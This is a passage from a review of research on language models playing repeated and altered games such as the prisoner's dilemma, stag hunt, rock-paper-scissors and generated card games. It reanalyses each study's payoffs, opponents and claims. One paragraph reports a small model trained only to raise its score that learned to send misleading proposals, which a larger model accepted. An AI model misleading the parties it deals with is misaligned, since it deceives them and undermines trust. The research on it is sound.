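| Always cooperate | Cooperates in all ten rounds | 80 | 100 |
| Always defect | Cooperates once, then defects | 45 | 50 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | Cooperates once, then defects | 90 | 95 |

After a single defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again, and Akata and colleagues describe it as unforgiving and selfish. "Unforgiving" fits, since its moves in all three matches match grim trigger exactly. "Selfish" is harder to defend, because GPT-4 lost the most points, 20, by not exploiting the program that always cooperated.

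Forgiving would also have lowered GPT-4's score. The third script cooperates from the second round on, whatever the other player does. A player who punished it once and then returned to cooperation would have earned 0 + 10 + 8 × 8 = 74 points, 16 fewer than GPT-4. The match can therefore show that a model doesn't forgive, but not that this is a mistake. Showing that would require an opponent that punishes defection. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium when the players know the length of the game.

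Two changes to the prompt help explain GPT-4's behaviour. When the researchers told it that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best reply. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. So GPT-4 could exploit a cooperator when it was given the cooperator's rule. Against the program that always cooperated, it never defected, so it got no evidence that defection would go unpunished.

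### Seeing a pattern without following it

Akata and colleagues found a clearer mistake in a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. The two players earn points only when they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other option reverses these amounts. People often solve this by taking turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternates between the options. GPT-4 chose the option that gave it more points in every round, so it matched the script in only five of the ten rounds and earned 50 points. It could have earned 85 by following the alternation.

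GPT-4 might have failed to recognise the script's pattern, so the researchers asked it to predict the script's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 onwards when it was playing, and from round 3 when it was observing a match between two other players. It could therefore predict the pattern but did not use it to choose its own moves. The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call *social chain-of-thought*. With this prompt, it began to alternate from round 5, matched the script in eight rounds out of ten, and raised its score from 50 to 71.

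To test whether this improvement carried over to human partners, the researchers recruited 195 people. Each played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. Participants knew their opponent might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4. In the battle of the sexes, people scored higher with the version that predicted first. The data were about 80 times as likely if the two versions differed as if they did not. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's scores were about the same with both versions, although both players cooperated slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first. Participants were also more likely to mistake this version for a human.

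### Opponents that defect at random

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now obsolete, play the prisoner's dilemma against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied the opponent's hostility by setting this probability at different values from 0 to 1. The models played 100 matches of 100 rounds at each setting.

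The study is most useful for its checks on whether the models understood the game. During test matches, the researchers asked the models about the rules (the lowest payoff in a round), the history (a player's move in round 5) and the current state (a player's total so far). For most types of question, 80% to 100% of the answers were correct. Llama 2 had trouble adding up points and moves, so the researchers put the totals in the prompt.

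The researchers also tested how much history to include in the prompt, using the program that always defects. With the full history, Llama 2 settled into defection after five to ten rounds, as it should, but then began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it always cooperated. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The other two models behaved the same with either amount of history. A ten-round experiment like that of Akata and colleagues would have ended before Llama 2 returned to cooperation. The researchers used a ten-round history for all the main matches, so Llama 2's results depend partly on that choice.

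In the main matches, Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated almost every time. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, and its cooperation rate rose most steeply when theirs was between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents, but never cooperated fully with friendly ones.

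Fontana and colleagues regard the rise in cooperation as a sign of at least some strategic behaviour, but defecting is the best reply to all of these random programs too. Llama 3 came close to that reply at every level except the last, where it gave up points by cooperating with a program it could have exploited freely. The models seem to have been returning cooperation for cooperation. That habit works against a partner who responds, but a hundred rounds should have been enough to show that these opponents weren't responding.

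The researchers also scored each model on five traits: how nice, forgiving and retaliatory it was, how often it defected without provocation ("troublemaking"), and how often it copied the opponent's last move. A cooperation rate combines these behaviours into one number. As opponents became friendlier, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave more and defected unprovoked less often, while Llama 3 kept defecting unprovoked until the opponent cooperated in every round. Axelrod describes tit-for-tat as nice, forgiving and retaliatory, but no model showed all three traits under the same conditions.

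Some of these traits reveal little about a model when it plays certain opponents. For example, a program that cooperates 20% of the time defects in the first round of four matches out of five, so a model that cooperates in the first round will usually count as nice against it. The finding that the models resemble grim trigger has a similar problem. Against a program that cooperates half the time, grim trigger cooperates for an average of two rounds and then defects for good, so its moves differ from those of always defect in only about two rounds out of a hundred. The claim in the paper's title is also weak, because it relies on earlier experiments in which people played each other rather than random programs.

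### Opponents that adapt

A model can't anticipate a random program's moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used programs that predict the player's next move and try to counter it. Psychologists use *mentalization* to mean working out what others believe and intend. To do well against these programs, a player has to consider which move the program expects.

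Sohail and colleagues' first test was a 150-round *inspection game*. The player is an employee who works or shirks, and the program is an employer who inspects or doesn't. The employee earns points by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when it doesn't. The program tracks how often the employee works and accounts for how its own inspections affect the employee's expectations. They tested 67 people and between 49 and 100 runs of each model. They gave some models a second prompt, taken from Akata and colleagues, that requires a prediction first.

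| Player | Successful rounds, ordinary prompt | Successful rounds, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 44.8% |

An employee who tossed a coin each time would succeed in half the rounds, whatever the employer did. With the ordinary prompt, three of the four models did much worse. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and DeepSeek in almost 99%, so the program could easily catch them. GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, did about as well as people.

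Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains from the second prompt to better prediction of the opponent. This is plausible for GPT-4.1, whose predictions were right more often than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse, yet both models' scores rose by 14 points or more, which brought DeepSeek to the score it would get by choosing moves at random. These two models probably gained mainly because the extra step made them vary their moves, which made them harder to exploit.

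The second test measures adaptivity more directly by having models play rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reason to different depths. The level-0 program tends to repeat its own past choices. The level-1 program expects the player to do this and chooses the move that would win. The level-2 program expects a level-1 player and counters its move. A player does best by reasoning one level deeper than the program, so the best strategy differs for each program. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z because models tend to favour certain moves when they see the usual names.

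Over 40 rounds per program, GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek at every level. With each additional level, the average score per round fell by 0.03 points for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. Asking DeepSeek to predict first halved its decline but did not improve its overall score. GPT-5 probably did not get these results with a single fixed habit, because deeper programs exploit the habits that beat shallower ones.

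The comparison with people is uneven. People played all three programs in a row, so they had to drop what had worked against the last one, whereas each run of a model played only one program. The models also had no time limit and were shown the last ten rounds in their prompts, while people had three seconds to choose and had to rely on memory. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge the difference in access to past rounds. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5 can adjust to opponents of different depth, but it does not test how quickly GPT-5 notices that an opponent has changed.

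In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in much longer matches. They had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 programs and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs in an earlier experiment. Some of the programs follow a simple pattern in 90% of rounds, such as choosing whatever beats their own last move, while others look for patterns in the player's choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the simpler patterns sooner. People eventually won about as often as these models against the programs with those patterns. Two of the pattern-seeking programs beat people and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more often than chance, but not the other three models.

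GPT-OSS-120B's results also got worse as matches went on, possibly because it made poor use of a long history. Wang and colleagues contrast the stronger models with older ones that had played a ten-round version of the game. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had done no better than random play, and GPT-4 had done worse than people. Models have improved fast enough between generations that a 2023 finding about "language models" may be wrong for later ones.

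A good score against an adaptive program doesn't prove that a model has worked out what the program believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this with a game of hide-and-seek, in which a seeker wins by matching the other player's choice and a hider wins by avoiding it. Their programs update explicit beliefs about the player, so the researchers knew both a program's beliefs and the exact probability of its next move. After training on recorded games, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored better in both roles against one of the more sophisticated programs. But when the researchers asked the trained model how likely the program was to make each move, its average squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%.

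GPT-5.4 had a milder form of this problem. When Xie and colleagues supplied the program's true beliefs, the model chose the best reply in 96% of decisions, up from 67%. It could use the information well but could not reliably infer it from the history of play. GPT-4 had the opposite weakness against the alternating script, predicting the moves correctly but not acting on its predictions. Both models lost points, so telling the two problems apart requires measuring prediction separately from play.

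### Choosing the opponents

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Akata and colleagues and of Fontana and colleagues, no scripted opponent rewarded cooperation, so the results can't show whether a model keeps cooperating when doing so earns it a higher score.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, included opponents that do reward cooperation. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning, in 50 matches against each of five programs. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each match lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave a 70% chance of another round after each one. At that chance of continuing, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 3 / 0.3 = 10 points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + 0.7 / 0.3, or about 7.3.

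The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to the best available move after reasoning. The last column shows how often a player who always defects would make that move.

| Opponent | Best reply | Model | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 83% | 100% |
| Always defect | Defect | 94% | 100% |
| Random | Defect | 87% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until it is triggered, then defect | 88% | 97% |
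| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 35% | 0% |

Only the results against tit-for-tat, in the last row, show that the model fails to sustain cooperation when it should. Without them, the model would look like a strong player, and a program that always defects would look even stronger. The model's probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Before reasoning, the model had given the best move a probability of 71%, so reasoning made its play worse.

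The 88% against grim trigger is misleading for a different reason. The model's probability of defecting was already 63% in the first ten rounds. Once it has triggered the punishment, defection is the best move, so the model gets credit in every later round for responding well to a situation it created. A count of good moves needs a total score beside it here, because the total reflects the points lost as a result of that first defection.

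The researchers also tracked how the model identified its opponent. As mutual defections filled the ten rounds of history in the prompt, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects. The two look identical in a long run of mutual defection. The model could have told them apart by giving up one point to cooperate once, since only tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the next round.

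Opponents that never change their rule also only partly test how quickly a model adapts. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched the opponent's rule mid-match, for example from cooperation to defection, and counted the rounds until play recovered. The design is sensible, but the results are hard to use because they don't name the models, they tested only ten people, and their abstract and introduction are inconsistent about whether people or models adapted faster.

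Even a varied set of scripts can miss some of a model's weaknesses. Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so researchers can train an opponent instead of writing one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a Qwen 2.5 7B model was trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B only to raise its own score. The players could send each other proposals, and the smaller model learned to make misleading ones, which the larger model accepted. Training against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result. The researchers then trained an opponent against a model whose own training had given it a style close to tit-for-tat. This opponent found no way to exploit the model and learned to cooperate. Such a test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might find a weakness that the first one missed.

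## Games with changed payoffs, labels or rules

A language model that plays the prisoner's dilemma well may be reasoning from the payoffs, or it may be repeating advice from its training data, since textbooks and websites have explained the game for decades. Testing it against scripted opponents doesn't show which, because a remembered rule such as tit-for-tat does well against many of them. Researchers therefore also use *altered games*, which are familiar games with changed payoffs, action names or rules. A model that reasons from the payoffs should change its play when the payoffs change, but not when only the action names do.

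The idea of changing a familiar game comes from tests of other skills. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models familiar tasks with one unfamiliar assumption, such as addition in base nine instead of base ten, and the models did much worse. The researchers called these tasks counterfactual, a name that some game studies have kept. In an early application to games, Heydari and Lore (2024) asked how much the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 depended on the structure of a social dilemma and how much on its setting.

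### Six models and four programs

Georgousis and colleagues applied the method to repeated games. They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 played both with and without extended thinking, for a total of eight players. Much stronger models have since replaced all six.

Each player used three prompts. The plain prompt asks only for a move, another asks the model to analyse its opponent step by step, and the last asks it to consider several perspectives before choosing. Each prompt also has a voting version, in which the model answers three times a round (five times in rock-paper-scissors) and the software plays the most common answer. The appendix lists a limit of 50 output tokens per answer, which seems too short for step-by-step reasoning, so comparisons between the prompts need some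 caution.

Matches lasted 16 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and 24 in rock-paper-scissors, but neither number appears in the printed prompts. Every player played against copies of itself under each of the three prompts and against four programs. Each pairing played five matches, or two with voting. The researchers recorded total points, cooperation rate, comprehension round, points per token and the share of invalid moves.

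One study altered the prisoner's dilemma in three ways. The first version keeps the payoffs but renames the actions to "stag" and "hare". The second keeps the original names but swaps the payoffs of 6 and 4, which turns the game into a stag hunt. The third makes both changes, which produces an ordinary stag hunt.

The four programs follow the same rules in every version, but a rule can produce very different behaviour once the payoffs change.

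| Program | Rule | In the prisoner's dilemma | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Plays an equilibrium of the stage game | Always defects | Apparently hunts stag at random, a third of the time |
| Alternating | Repeats a fixed pattern | Alternates between defecting and cooperating | Alternates between hare and stag |
| Frequency | Best reply to the model's most common move so far | Defects | Hunts what the model has hunted most |
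| Last-move | Best reply to the model's last move | Defects | Copies the model's last move |

### In the dilemma, every program calls for defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whichever move the opponent makes, so the frequency and last-move programs defect in every round after the model's first move. Georgousis and colleagues call the last-move program a variant of tit-for-tat, but in this game it never rewards cooperation. Always defecting is the best play against all four programs. Against the alternating program, it earns 6 points in eight rounds and 2 in the other eight, so a player can reach the maximum of 64 without noticing the pattern.

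The table gives average points with the plain prompt. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Player | Copy of itself | Equilibrium program | Alternating program | Last-move program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.0 | 29.8 | 54.2 | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 64.0 | 29.8 | 52.8 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 31.4 | 55.8 | 32.2 |
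| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 32.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 62.6 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 24.2 | 53.8 | 25.8 |
| Always defect | 32 | 32 | 64 | 32 or 36 |

The highest scores against the alternating program went to players who hardly cooperated with anyone, so high scores may not show that models had recognised the program's cycle, which is how Georgousis and colleagues read them. With the step-by-step prompt and voting, Sonnet 4 with thinking earned 64 in both of its matches and never cooperated. Its habit of defection, shared by DeepSeek R1, puts both models ahead against the programs but last against their own copies. The comprehension round also favours defectors, since always defecting guarantees a value of 1. On this measure, Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 1.2 against the alternating program and Llama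 3.3 averaged 14.

Mistral Large does worst against the programs. Georgousis and colleagues call it unstable, but it may have been following a steady rule, win-stay-lose-shift, that does badly against a permanent defector. With the plain prompt, it earned about 24 points against that opponent, cooperated in half the rounds and had a comprehension round of about 16, which are exactly the values win-stay-lose-shift produces. The rule also cooperates with a copy of itself, as Mistral Large mostly did.

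Some of the other instability comes from invalid moves, which are answers the software could not use. With the prompt that asks for several perspectives, Mistral Large averaged 18.6 points against the permanent defector, with a standard deviation of 10.6. Making a legal move every round earns between 16 and 32 points in this match, and five totals in that range cannot have both that low an average and that wide a spread, so at least one match must have included rounds that earned nothing. Similarly, DeepSeek R1 with the step-by-step prompt averaged 23.6 points against the last-move program while almost never cooperating, although always defecting earns at least 32. Invalid moves were rare overall, but they seem to have been concentrated in a few matches, where they changed the scores a lot.

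The models rank differently again on efficiency, measured in points per 1,000 tokens. Mistral Large had the highest efficiency in the ordinary dilemma with the plain prompt, at 27, compared with 7 for Sonnet 4. For Sonnet 3.5, switching from the plain prompt to step-by-step answers with voting cut efficiency from 18 to 3, although it earned 64 points against copies of itself either way.

### New payoffs and new names

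The first version of the paper by Georgousis and colleagues, from March 2026, appears to have two sets of results switched in its appendix. The table captioned as the dilemma with new names gives several models 96 points against a copy of themselves, with cooperation rates of 100%. Sixteen rounds of mutual cooperation would earn 64 points with the dilemma's payoffs and 96 with stag hunt payoffs. The table for the version with both new names and new payoffs shows the reverse, 64 points where steady cooperation should earn 96. The discussion follows the captions, so it credits the new names with making models more cooperative towards some programs, when the likely cause is the new payoffs. The researchers have since posted a second version.

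The next table shows these results switched back. Each figure is a player's average points against copies of itself over 45 matches, which cover the nine pairings of the three prompts without voting. Steady cooperation earns 64 points in the dilemma and 96 in the stag hunt, and steady defection earns 32 in both.

| Player | Dilemma, usual names | Dilemma, stag and hare | Stag hunt, cooperate and defect | Stag hunt, usual names |
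|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64 | 63 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 64 | 62 | 96 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 37 | 35 | 72 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 53 | 68 | 88 |

The models that scored 96 were already cooperating with their copies in the dilemma. Sonnet 3.5 cooperated in every round of both games, and its score rose from 64 to 96 only because the same moves earned more points. A program that always cooperates would have done equally well. Georgousis and colleagues nevertheless treat the scores of 96 as evidence of "genuine sensitivity to altered incentives" and describe the best models as moving from the dilemma's logic of defection to cooperation.

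There is better evidence that Sonnet 4 with thinking responds to payoffs. With the same action names in both games, it cooperated with its copies in about 12% of rounds in the dilemma and 67% in the stag hunt. The paper counts it among the less robust models because its stag hunt scores are well below 96 and vary widely between matches. But its moves changed in the right direction between the two games, and by more than those of the highest-scoring models.

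The same results also count against the paper's explanation that extra deliberation makes Sonnet 4 overthink and play worse. Thinking lowered its average in the ordinary dilemma from 42 to 37, but raised it from 57 to 72 when the payoffs changed. For Sonnet 3.7, thinking made almost no difference in any version.

DeepSeek R1 kept choosing the equivalent of hare in most rounds. That can be a sensible reply to a partner who does the same, as the copies it was playing did. But over sixteen rounds, it had good reason to test whether its partner would switch to stag. A player who hunts stag alone for one round loses only one point, while every later round of joint stag hunting gives each player 4 points more than a round of hare.

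Changing only the names made little difference to most players, but Mistral Large was an exception. It scored 8 points higher in the dilemma when the actions had their usual names, and 20 points higher in the stag hunt when they were called stag and hare. These differences are too large to be chance with this many matches. If the word "cooperate" simply encouraged the model to cooperate, the usual dilemma names should also have raised its score in the stag hunt, but they lowered it. The pattern fits a model that uses what it learned about each game in training, which helps it less when the names don't match the payoffs. Sonnet 4 shows the same pattern, though less clearly because its scores vary so much.

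### Programs in the stag hunt

We learn more from the programs in the stag hunt than in the dilemma, because in the stag hunt no single action, repeated every round, is the best reply to all of them. The exception is the equilibrium program, which hunts stag with probability one third. The game is in equilibrium when both players do this, as it is when both always hunt stag or both always hunt hare. Against the program, stag earns 6 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 8/3 points on average, and hare earns 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 8/3 as well, so every strategy averages 42.7 points over sixteen rounds. The players averaged 42.8 against it over all prompts without voting.

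Georgousis and colleagues describe this program as deterministic and conclude that the new payoffs made the program harder for models to understand. If the program was randomising in this way, there was nothing for models to understand, and the differences between them in this match are due to chance.

Against the alternating program, the best reply is to hunt stag when it does and hare when it does, which earns 8 × 6 + 8 × 2 = 64 points. Always hunting stag earns 56, and always hunting hare earns 48. With the original action names and no voting, the players averaged about 50, and the best average for any player and prompt was 58. Most players would have scored higher by hunting stag every time. With voting, Mistral Large scored 40, the lowest possible total, under two of its three prompts. A player can get this score by copying the program's last move, because the two moves then differ in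 every round.

The last-move program also now behaves like tit-for-tat, because the best reply to stag is stag and the best reply to hare is hare, although its opening move seems to vary. A player who hunts stag in all 16 rounds earns 16 × 6 = 96 points if the program opens with stag, and 1 + 15 × 6 = 91 if it opens with hare. With the plain prompt and the original names, the players' averages ranged from 34 for DeepSeek R1 to 75 for Mistral Large.

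The averages combine two very different kinds of match. Sonnet 3.5 averaged 59.2 with a standard deviation of 33.6, which is consistent with two matches of 96 points and three of about 35. In some matches the players hunted stag from the start, and in others they settled into hunting hare for the rest of the match. If Sonnet 3.5 had hunted stag once, the program would have returned to stag in the next round. Sonnet 3.5 had cooperated perfectly with its own copies, but it never had to repair a conflict in those matches.

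### Rock-paper-scissors with a triple payoff

Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. When paper beats rock, the winner gains 3 points and the loser loses 3. The other two wins are still worth 1 point.

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its opponent's average payoffs are then:

rock: s − 3p

paper: 3r − s

scissors: p − r.

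In equilibrium, none of these expected payoffs can be above zero, and setting all three to zero gives r = p and s = 3r. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the player should choose rock 1/5 of the time, paper 1/5 and scissors 3/5. Scissors, the action outside the high-stakes pair, is played most. The player chooses rock less often because it can lose 3 points, and paper less often because there are fewer rocks for it to beat.

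Georgousis and colleagues do not work out these numbers, and they describe the change as a shift towards actions with higher rewards. That is wrong for paper, which has the highest reward but whose share should fall from 1/3 to 1/5. A player who always chose paper would lose a point a round to an opponent who always chose scissors.

An opponent can now exploit a player who keeps choosing all three moves equally often. An opponent who always plays paper gains 3 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average of 2/3 of a point a round, or 16 points over 24 rounds. But two players who both choose at random with equal probabilities still average zero against each other, because any two players with the same strategy do, however bad that strategy is. Playing against the equilibrium program doesn't reveal the mistake either, since every strategy averages zero against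 it.

Playing against programs with predictable moves does not test whether a model adapts to the new payoffs either. A player that expects rock should play paper whether the win is worth 1 point or 3. Against a program that cycles through the three moves, a player that ties for one full cycle and then wins every round earns 21 points in the ordinary game and 35 in the altered one. Sonnet 3.7 with thinking averaged exactly 21 and 35 with the plain prompt and voting, so it may well have made the same moves in both games. Georgousis and colleagues take such high scores as a sign that models adapt to the new payoffs, but a model can earn them without taking those payoffs into account.

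The paper reports that many models chose the three moves about equally often, but it has no table of move frequencies, which would have shown directly whether any model favoured scissors. The spread of scores gives indirect evidence of how the models played. If two players choose at random with equal probabilities, a player's total score over 24 rounds should have a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. Against a copy with the same plain prompt, Sonnet 3.7's total had a standard deviation of 20.1 and Mistral Large's had one of 2.8, and both averages were close to zero. Sonnet 3.7's copies probably fell into patterns that let one exploit the other for long stretches, while Mistral Large's probably made the same moves and tied.

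### Rock-paper-scissors with reversed rules

The other change to rock-paper-scissors keeps all wins at 1 point but reverses the rules, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Georgousis and colleagues classify this as a change of labels, since swapping the names rock and paper would restore the ordinary game. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. The prompt states the new rules, so a model that follows them should find this game no harder than the ordinary one.

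The table shows average points against the program that cycles through the three moves. The first three columns are for the plain prompt.

| Player | Ordinary game | Triple payoff | Reversed rules | Reversed rules, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.6 | 35.0 | −12.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 19.6 | 28.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
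| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | 34.4 | −2.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | 30.6 | −7.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | 13.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | 15.2 | −7.4 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | 34.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Maximum | 24 | 40 | 24 | 24 |

Against this program, most models made a healthy profit with the triple payoff, but the reversed rules turned a profit into a loss for seven of the eight players. These results suggest the opposite of Georgousis and colleagues' conclusion that changed payoffs are a harder test than changed labels.

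Random play would average zero, so a player that does clearly worse must be choosing moves that are related to the program's, but in the wrong way. It could do this by predicting the program's next move and answering it by the ordinary rules. Mistral Large is the most extreme example. With the plain prompt and voting, it won all 24 rounds in both of its matches in the ordinary game. In the version that combines reversed rules with a triple payoff, it scored −40 in both matches, the score for losing every round. It may have predicted the program correctly and applied the old rules, or it may have repeated a cycle of its own that happened to be in step with the program's moves. In either case, it kept losing to the end, even though its prompt listed its earlier losses.

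The step-by-step prompt helped Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 follow the reversed rules. The other models (Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large) averaged below zero with all six versions of the prompt.

Reversing the rules separates memory from reasoning unusually well because the remembered answer now loses. Under most of the other changes, the remembered answer can still work. Tripling a payoff doesn't change the right reply to a predictable move, and a model that always cooperates with its copies can earn the maximum in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The stag hunt is a textbook game, so even a model that changes its play correctly may be recalling the standard advice for that game. A model can also fail for reasons other than memory. DeepSeek R1, for example, may have understood the stag hunt but doubted that its partner would cooperate.

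The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper makes. Some of these models relied on familiar rules even when the prompt contradicted them, and for two Claude models, asking them to reason first greatly reduced the problem. The scores are not a general ranking of how well the models reason about incentives.

### Games that no model has seen

Another approach is to use games that are too new for a model to have read about. GAMA-Bench, which Jen-tse Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early step toward this. It has eight classic multiplayer games whose settings researchers can vary, and a scoring system that adjusts to those settings. A model could not rely on one remembered answer for every setting, but the games themselves were well known.

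*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new two-player card games with hidden cards and chips to win, a family that includes simple forms of poker. The program chooses the deck, the number of cards in each hand, the order of betting and any extra phases, such as auctions or rounds in which both players move at once. It also sets conditions under which parts of the game take place. The stored settings and a single number, the seed, are enough to recreate a game.

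One of these games uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and 10 chips. Between the two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of losing a chip for doing so. At the end, a pair of jacks adds 3 to the value of a hand and each king subtracts 3. No textbook gives advice on this game, and much of what a model has learned about ordinary poker, such as the value of a king, would mislead it.

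The generator rejects games that take too long, favour one seat too strongly or contain parts that almost never come into play. It kept 2,000 of the 12,351 games it produced, and the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible. They rated each game on five kinds of difficulty:

- *State space* is the number of different situations a player can face.
- *Temporal contingency* is how much the best move now depends on what happens later in the deal.
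- *Opponent dependence* is how much the best move depends on who the opponent is.
- *Information* is how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- *Precision* is how much a small departure from the best move costs.

They estimated all five by having simple programs play the games, so the ratings do not depend on how language models did.

Twelve models then played 40,412 matches. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that neither model benefited from the better position. The difference between two models' ratings is the predicted gap in chips gained per game. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating at +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at +0.63 or +0.64. These four are too close to rank with confidence, since GPT-6 Astra's true rating could plausibly be anywhere from +0.52 to +0.94. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1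 were both rated +0.45.

Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56, two chips behind the next model. It is the only model here that Georgousis and colleagues also tested, and in their experiments it earned the maximum against copies of itself in almost every version of the dilemma and the stag hunt. Those matches required little more than steady cooperation, which gains nothing in a game where one player's chips come from the other.

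The gap between the best and worst models grew with difficulty, from 3.3 chips a game over all 50 games to 5.6 over the eight hardest. Part of this growth reflects higher stakes. With all payoffs on a common scale, the gap was 1.35 times as large in the hardest games as over all 50, compared with 1.7 times before rescaling. The factor that mattered most was temporal contingency, or how much the best move depends on later play. The gap was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 in the third with the most.

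The tournament ranks models only against each other, so Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated exact equilibria for 27 games to provide a fixed standard that does not depend on which models took part. The strongest models earned about as much as an equilibrium player would, while weaker ones lost to equilibrium play.

A model cannot have memorized the solution to a new game, but it can still use general knowledge, such as when to bluff or why a bet can be informative. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the transfer of such knowledge as part of what they want to measure. That seems reasonable, since people also bring experience from one game to the next. In the study, a model's rating predicted its results in further new games better than a leaderboard of general ability did. These included card games without betting, a board game, a market and a negotiation, so the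 ratings seem to measure more than skill at one type of card game.

Each match in GENSTRAT's tournament is a single deal. Models have no memory of earlier deals and are told nothing about their opponent. They can respond to bets within a deal, but the tournament can't test whether they would learn an opponent's habits over many rounds, punish a betrayal or build trust. In a separate test, telling models the rule that a scripted opponent followed raised their results by about 0.7 chips a game. Finding out whether models could work out the rule themselves would require repeated play against the same opponent.

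## Rescaled payoffs and reworded prompts

An *invariance test* changes something that ought to make no difference to how a model plays, such as the units of the payoffs or the layout of the prompt, and checks whether play stays the same. If the model cooperates less because of such a change, something other than the rules is affecting its moves. The altered games in the previous section change the rules themselves, which ought to affect play, so people can argue about whether a model should have cooperated less.

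### Why the size of the payoffs should not matter

The cleanest invariance test multiplies every payoff by the same positive number k. If a player expects to earn x points by cooperating and y by defecting, it expects kx and ky after the change. Whichever was larger is still larger, so every best reply and every Nash equilibrium stays the same. This also holds in repeated games, because the totals are multiplied by k as well. For example, k cancels out of the threshold for grim trigger. The predicted effect on the cooperation rate is therefore zero.

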